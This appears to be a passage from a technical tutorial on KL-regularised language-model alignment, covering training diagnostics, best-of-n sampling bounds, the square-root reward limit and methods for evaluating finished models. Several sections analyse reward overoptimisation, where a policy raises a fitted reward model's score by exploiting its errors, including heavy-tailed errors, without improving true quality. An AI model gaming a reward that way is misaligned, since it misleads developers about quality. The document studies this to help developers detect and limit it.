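A flat reward curve or a small gradient does not show that training has reached the optimum, since low reward variance produces both at the very start. These quantities are more informative:

- **The penalised score, r̂ − βt.** At the exact optimum over all policies, it is the same for every response to a prompt. In the running example at β = 1, its variance over the policy's responses is 0.61 for the base model, 0.17 for the β = 2 optimum and zero for the β = 1 optimum. Developers should also score responses from other sources. If one of them scores far above the policy's average, the policy is not at that optimum.
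- **The slope of t against the fitted reward, for responses to the same prompt.** At the optimum it is 1/β. A slope of 0.5 in a run with β = 1 means that the policy has moved only as far as a penalty of β = 2 would allow.
- **The DPO log-ratio differences on the training pairs.** If they are still growing when training stops, the run has not reached a minimiser, and the stopping time has determined the result.
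- **The log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses, separately.** If both fall, developers need to read new samples to see where the probability went, because displacement can be helpful or harmful.
- **KL on fresh responses from the current policy.** In short test runs, a larger β should reduce it. If it makes no difference, the penalty's gradient is probably wrong. A clearly negative average of t means that the responses did not come from the policy whose probabilities the program used, since a true KL divergence is never negative.

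Uneven penalised scores can also mean that the network cannot represent the optimum. Training for longer or with a lower learning rate, then repeating the run with a larger policy, helps separate the two causes.

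## Quality gained per unit of distance from the base model

Even an optimal policy can gain only a limited amount of reward at a given KL divergence from the base model. Developers care about this limit because they use KL divergence as a rough measure of how much of the base model's general ability training has preserved.

A small KL divergence rules out large changes in common behaviour. Suppose a property of responses, such as containing a refusal, has frequency p under the base model and q under the trained policy. Sorting responses into those with the property and those without it can only lower the KL divergence, so

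q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL(π ‖ π_ref).

At a distance of 0.1 nats, a property found in 10% of the base model's responses can appear in at most 26% of the trained policy's, and one found in 50% can appear in at most 72%. The limit is much weaker for rare responses, as the earlier one-in-a-million example showed.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling improves quality by moving away from the base model's distribution, without any training. It draws n responses from the base model, scores them with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one.

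Let U be the share of the base model's responses that score lower than a given response. If there are no ties and each individual response is unlikely, best-of-n is n · U^(n−1) times as likely as the base model to produce that response, because the other n − 1 draws must all score lower. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Garbacea and Veitch, 2024) points out that best-of-n and the regularised optimum both multiply the base model's probabilities by an increasing function of the reward.

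The KL divergence is the average of log n + (n − 1) log U over the returned responses. For these, U is the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1, and the average of its logarithm is −1/n. This gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, explain the win rate over the base model by counting. Best-of-n chooses from n responses, and the base model produces one more. The base model's response is the best of all n + 1 with probability 1/(n + 1), so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1), assuming that the scorer is perfect and the response with the higher reward always wins.

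| n | KL (nats) | Win rate | Highest possible win rate at that KL | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 67.6% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% | 2.3 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 94.1% | 8.3 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 32.3 |

The fourth column comes from the closed-form solution with U as the reward, and it shows that hardly any policy could do better than best-of-n at the same distance. The last column uses a χ² formula from *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024), which gives a coverage coefficient of n²/(2n − 1). Best-of-n also never makes any response more than n times as likely as it is under the base model, a limit that other policies with the same KL may lack.

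Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL formula, which researchers long treated as exact, is only an upper bound, because a real model can produce the same response twice. For the same reason, n/(n + 1) is only an upper bound on the win rate. With two equally likely responses, the KL divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats and the win rate never exceeds 75%, however large n is. The KL formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1. It was much too high for a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters answering "What is the capital of France?", even when n was only about 20.

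In the running example with three responses, best-of-4 returns them with probabilities of 0.06, 0.35 and 0.59, a distribution 0.56 nats from the base model. It beats the base model 77% of the time if the higher reward always wins, but only 67% of the time with the noisy Bradley–Terry judges.

Beirami and colleagues also analyse a sampler that keeps drawing until a response passes a fixed score. If a share w of the base model's responses pass, the KL divergence is log(1/w) and the win rate is 1 − w/2. This sampler reaches an 80% win rate with 2.5 draws on average, at a KL divergence of 0.92 nats. Best-of-n needs 4 draws for the same win rate, but its KL divergence is 0.64 nats. The better choice depends on whether computation or distance from the base model is more tightly limited.

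### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Best-of-n draws n responses for every answer. Developers can do this sampling during training instead, by fine-tuning the model on the responses that best-of-n selects. Meta did this for Llama 2. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this fine-tuning reproduces the best-of-n distribution, and the trained model then needs only one draw per answer.

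Gui and colleagues' method also uses the worst of the n responses. Under the best-of-n distribution, the log-ratios of the best and worst draws differ on average by

(n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)),

which is 5.5 for n = 4. The method combines fine-tuning on the best responses with a squared loss like IPO's, with this number as the target. The choice of n therefore replaces the choice of β.

A model fine-tuned to imitate the reward model's choices learns the mistakes along with the good choices. The hard limit on probability ratios also no longer holds, because fine-tuning changes parameters that all responses share.

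### The square-root limit on reward

The win rate cannot exceed 100%, but average reward can keep rising. The closed-form solution limits how fast. No policy's regularised objective can exceed β log Z, so if r̄ is the base model's average reward, every policy and every β satisfy

gain − β · KL ≤ β · log(average of exp((r − r̄)/β) over the base model's responses).

Suppose the base model's rewards are sub-Gaussian, which means roughly that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The right side is then at most σ²/(2β), so the gain is at most β · KL + σ²/(2β). This is smallest at β = σ/√(2 · KL), which gives

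gain ≤ σ · √(2 · KL).

If a policy is already at the limit, doubling its gain therefore takes at least four times the distance. Mroueh stresses that the limit depends on how the base model's rewards are distributed, so no training algorithm can exceed it. Rewards within a range of width w satisfy the condition with σ = w/2. In the running example, σ is 1 and the β = 1 optimum is 0.32 nats from the base model. The limit at that distance is 0.80, and the actual gain is 0.65. But most reward models have no built-in range, because their last layer can return any number.

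### The exact limit and how to predict it

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replace the upper bound with an equation. If π_opt is the optimum for a given β, its gain in reward is exactly

β · [ KL(π_opt ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π_opt) ].

We can derive it by writing the reward as β times the log-ratio plus β log Z, averaging this over each policy's responses, and subtracting one average from the other. In the running example, the two divergences are 0.323 and 0.327, and their sum is the gain of 0.65.

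Monteiro Paes and colleagues go too far in claiming that the equation disproves the square-root law. If the base model's rewards follow a normal distribution, both divergences equal σ²/(2β²), and the exact gain is σ²/β. This equals σ√(2 · KL), so the old bound is the exact limit in this case. For other sub-Gaussian rewards, the bound still holds, and the equation gives how far the true limit lies below it.

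The more useful result is a way to predict the limit before any training:

1. Draw N responses to a prompt from the base model and score them.
2. Give each response the weight exp(r/β).
3. The predicted gain is the weighted average reward minus the plain average.
4. The predicted KL divergence is the weighted average reward divided by β, minus the log of the average weight.

Repeating the last three steps for many values of β gives the highest reward attainable at each distance. Fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt were typically enough in the experiments, but small values of β need more because a few high-scoring responses then receive most of the weight. With N samples per prompt, the predicted KL cannot exceed log N, or 9.2 nats for 10,000 samples, so the method cannot describe policies very far from the base model.

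Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared best-of-n, PPO and GRPO with this limit on two tasks. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts and a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model to give safe answers to harmful prompts. Best-of-n stayed on or near the limit for all n tested, from 1 to 10,000. PPO and GRPO fell well below it at every distance, even with the best settings from an extensive search.

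Part of best-of-n's advantage comes from using far more computation for each answer. The same reward model guided the optimisation and measured the gain, so the comparison shows how well each method optimises a score but does not establish how good the responses were.

For imperfect rewards, Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare the optimum for the true reward with the optimum for a fitted one at the same β. If both rewards are bounded, the loss in true reward is at most

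C_β · (standard deviation of the true reward) · (root-mean-square reward error),

where the base model's responses supply both averages and C_β depends on β. As in the earlier example of an overrated response, the same error can do far more damage when β is small.

The bound also gives a reason to average several reward models. If their errors are independent and average to zero, the loss from using the mean of k models shrinks like 1/√k. Reward models trained on the same comparisons usually share some errors, such as overrating long answers, and averaging cannot remove those. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2024 that such ensembles reduce but do not eliminate the exploitation of reward errors.

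### Overoptimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the damage from imperfect rewards. Having people judge true quality would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's score on the gold model.

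The proxy's score kept rising, roughly in line with the square root of KL, as Mroueh notes. The gold score rose at first and then fell. With d = √KL, these curves fitted the gold score:

- best-of-n: d · (a − b · d);
- reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d).

The positive numbers a and b differed between the two methods and changed smoothly with the proxy's size. For best-of-n, the curve is a√KL − b · KL, a gain proportional to the square root of the distance minus a loss proportional to the distance. It peaks at √KL = a/(2b). If a were 1 and b were 0.25, the gold score would peak at 4 nats, with n at about 150, and return to the base model's level at 16 nats.

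Larger proxy reward models reached higher peak gold scores. In the PPO runs, a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the base model, so its effect resembled that of stopping early. The formulas summarize experiments with models that are small by current standards, and no theorem guarantees that other reward models will follow them.

Direct methods show the same pattern, even though they have no separate proxy to exploit. In 2024, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues trained models with DPO, IPO and SLiC under many KL budgets and measured their win rates. Quality rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the base model, and the fall often began before the end of the first pass over the data. DPO's decline over extra passes in the χPO experiments fits this pattern.

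### Light and heavy tails in the reward error

The average true reward can keep rising without a peak even when the fitted reward is imperfect. Suppose the fitted reward is V + X, where V is the true reward and the error X is independent of V under the base model. The closed-form solution multiplies the base model's probabilities by exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). If the average of exp(X/β) is finite, the two factors act separately, and the average of V rises exactly as it would with no error.

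Optimizing the error in the reward also moves the policy away from the base model. If the true reward V and the error X both follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the true gain is 1/β and the KL divergence is 1/β², twice what a perfect reward would need for the same gain. The true gain is therefore about 71% of the best possible at any given distance, and the gain never falls as the policy moves further.

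When errors in the fitted reward are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise that reward substantially without moving far from the base model or improving true quality. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t², so that one response in 10¹² has an error above a million. If a policy returns such responses 0.1% of the time and otherwise copies the base model, its fitted reward rises by at least about 1,000, but its KL divergence is at most 0.001 × log(10¹²), or 0.028 nats. Even at β = 10, the KL penalty is only 0.28. True quality does not improve because responses with huge errors are no better than average.

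*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) uses a fixed KL budget instead of β. A budget doesn't remove this danger either, because the policy above fits within 0.03 nats, and more extreme versions have a higher fitted reward at a smaller distance from the base model.

The outcome depends on whether the penalty grows faster than the error. Moving probability to responses with errors X above t adds a penalty of about β · log(1/P(X > t)) per unit of probability moved. For normal errors, this penalty grows like t², so it eventually exceeds the error at every β. For exponential errors, it grows like t, so whether it exceeds the error depends on β. For heavier tails, it grows more slowly than t, so the error eventually exceeds the penalty at every β.

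Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso proved general versions of both results in 2024. They also found that the tails of existing reward models were consistent with light-tailed error. Clipping rewards also rules out the extreme case, because bounded rewards keep the optimum within 2R′/β nats of the base model. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton still saw true quality fall, which light-tailed, independent errors cannot explain. This is probably because real errors depend on quality, for instance when a reward model overrates strange responses that people would dislike.

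### Choosing among samples with a learned reward

Best-of-n with a fitted reward is also open to overoptimisation. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume that the reward model has a root-mean-square error of ε on the base model's responses. They bound how far best-of-n falls short, on true average reward, of a comparison policy with coverage coefficient C. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the reward range, the gap is at most

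C/n + ε√n.

Drawing more responses makes a good one more likely to appear, which reduces C/n. But best-of-n can make a response up to n times as likely as it is under the base model, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz argument from the first section, the average error on its choices can be √n times as large as ε. With C = 16 and ε = 0.01, the sum of C/n and ε√n is smallest at an n of about 217, where it is 0.22. The theoretical optimum for any selection method is of order ε√C, or 0.04. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case best-of-n cannot reach this rate for any choice of n.

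Their alternative draws from the optimum for a χ² penalty, which χPO approximates by training:

1. Draw n responses and find the number λ for which the weights max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β) average 1.
2. Draw new responses one at a time, and accept each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight.
3. Return the first accepted response, or one further draw if none passes.

With a well-chosen β, the χ² method achieves the best possible rate, and its guarantee doesn't deteriorate as n grows. On GSM8K with a general-purpose reward model, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, while the χ² method avoided the decline.

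Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that average reward is the wrong measure when people only compare responses. They note that, in practice, well-tuned best-of-n mostly either produced better responses than the χ² method or needed fewer samples. They measure the policy by its win rate and the reward model by how often it misorders two base-model responses. Under these measures, best-of-n with the right n is optimal up to a logarithm. The worst cases for average reward rely on rare responses with very high rewards, and missing these barely lowers the win rate.

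Too large an n still does harm, so Sriraman and Block propose drawing n responses and returning a random one from the top n/M. With n = 1,000 and M = 20, this means any of the best 50. Up to a constant, the shortfall in win rate is at most

(the part of the comparison policy beyond M times the base model) + M · (misordering rate) + 1/n.

M now controls how heavily the method relies on the reward model and still has to be chosen, but raising n can only improve the bound. The χ² method can be arbitrarily worse than this one on win rate, so the choice between them depends on whether the size of a reward carries information beyond its rank.

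These results take the reward model as given. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, ask when one can learn from data alone to choose a good response. In their setting, every response is either good or bad, and the base model gives a good one with probability at least γ. The training data contain k labeled base-model responses to each prompt.

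The answer depends on what they call the alignment dimension, d, of the candidate rewards. This is the largest number of response pairs for which the candidates include every way of labeling one response in each pair good and the other bad. Learning is possible exactly when d is finite. Their method learns to pick the good response from a mixed pair (one good, one bad), then runs a tournament among the k responses to a new prompt. If it judges every mixed pair correctly, each good response beats all the bad ones, so the overall winner is good.

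To fail on at most a fraction ε of new prompts, it is enough to take

k ≥ (1/γ) · log(2/ε) and about (k²/ε) · (d + log(1/δ)) labelled prompts,

up to constants and logarithms. For γ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, k is 15. With d = 10 and δ = 0.05, the second expression is about 29,000.

Hanneke and colleagues also show why comparing responses can be easier than labelling them good or bad. Suppose the responses to each prompt have a known order of quality, but the cut-off between good and bad varies unpredictably between prompts. A fitted good-or-bad reward cannot locate the cut-off for a new prompt, but the highest-ranked response is always good if any response is. In another example, a pessimistic rule rejects both available responses because neither is certain to be good, although the problem is learnable. The theorem covers only good-or-bad rewards, which suit tasks with checkable answers. It remains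 open whether fitting a real-valued reward would avoid the first failure.

### Checking a finished model

Developers can estimate a finished model's KL divergence as they do during training, by averaging the log-ratio over the model's own responses. Sampling and the probability calculation must use the same settings. If the log-ratios have a standard deviation of 10 nats, 1,000 responses give a 95% interval of about ±0.6 nats.

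For the win rate, judges compare one response from each model on fresh prompts, in random order, with ties counting as a half. If p is the observed win rate over n independent comparisons, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 1,000 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for a win rate is about ±3 points near 50% and ±2.5 points near 80%. Narrowing it to ±1 point near 50% takes about 9,600 comparisons. Ten comparisons on each of 100 prompts give less precision than one on each of 1,000, because results on the same prompt tend to agree. If two models are each compared with the base model in separate sets of 1,000 comparisons, the difference between their win rates is uncertain by up to about ±4.4 points, so comparing the two models directly is more informative. These intervals don't account for judges' biases.

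Win rates and KL estimates can barely detect rare responses. Suppose the trained model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 responses. A sample of 1,000 has only a 10% chance of containing one, and these answers change the win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. A KL estimate from the same sample would usually miss them too.

If a model produces no failures in 1,000 responses, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 responses without a failure, far too many for people to read. Developers therefore need automatic detectors for the failures they can name, and prompts designed to provoke those failures.
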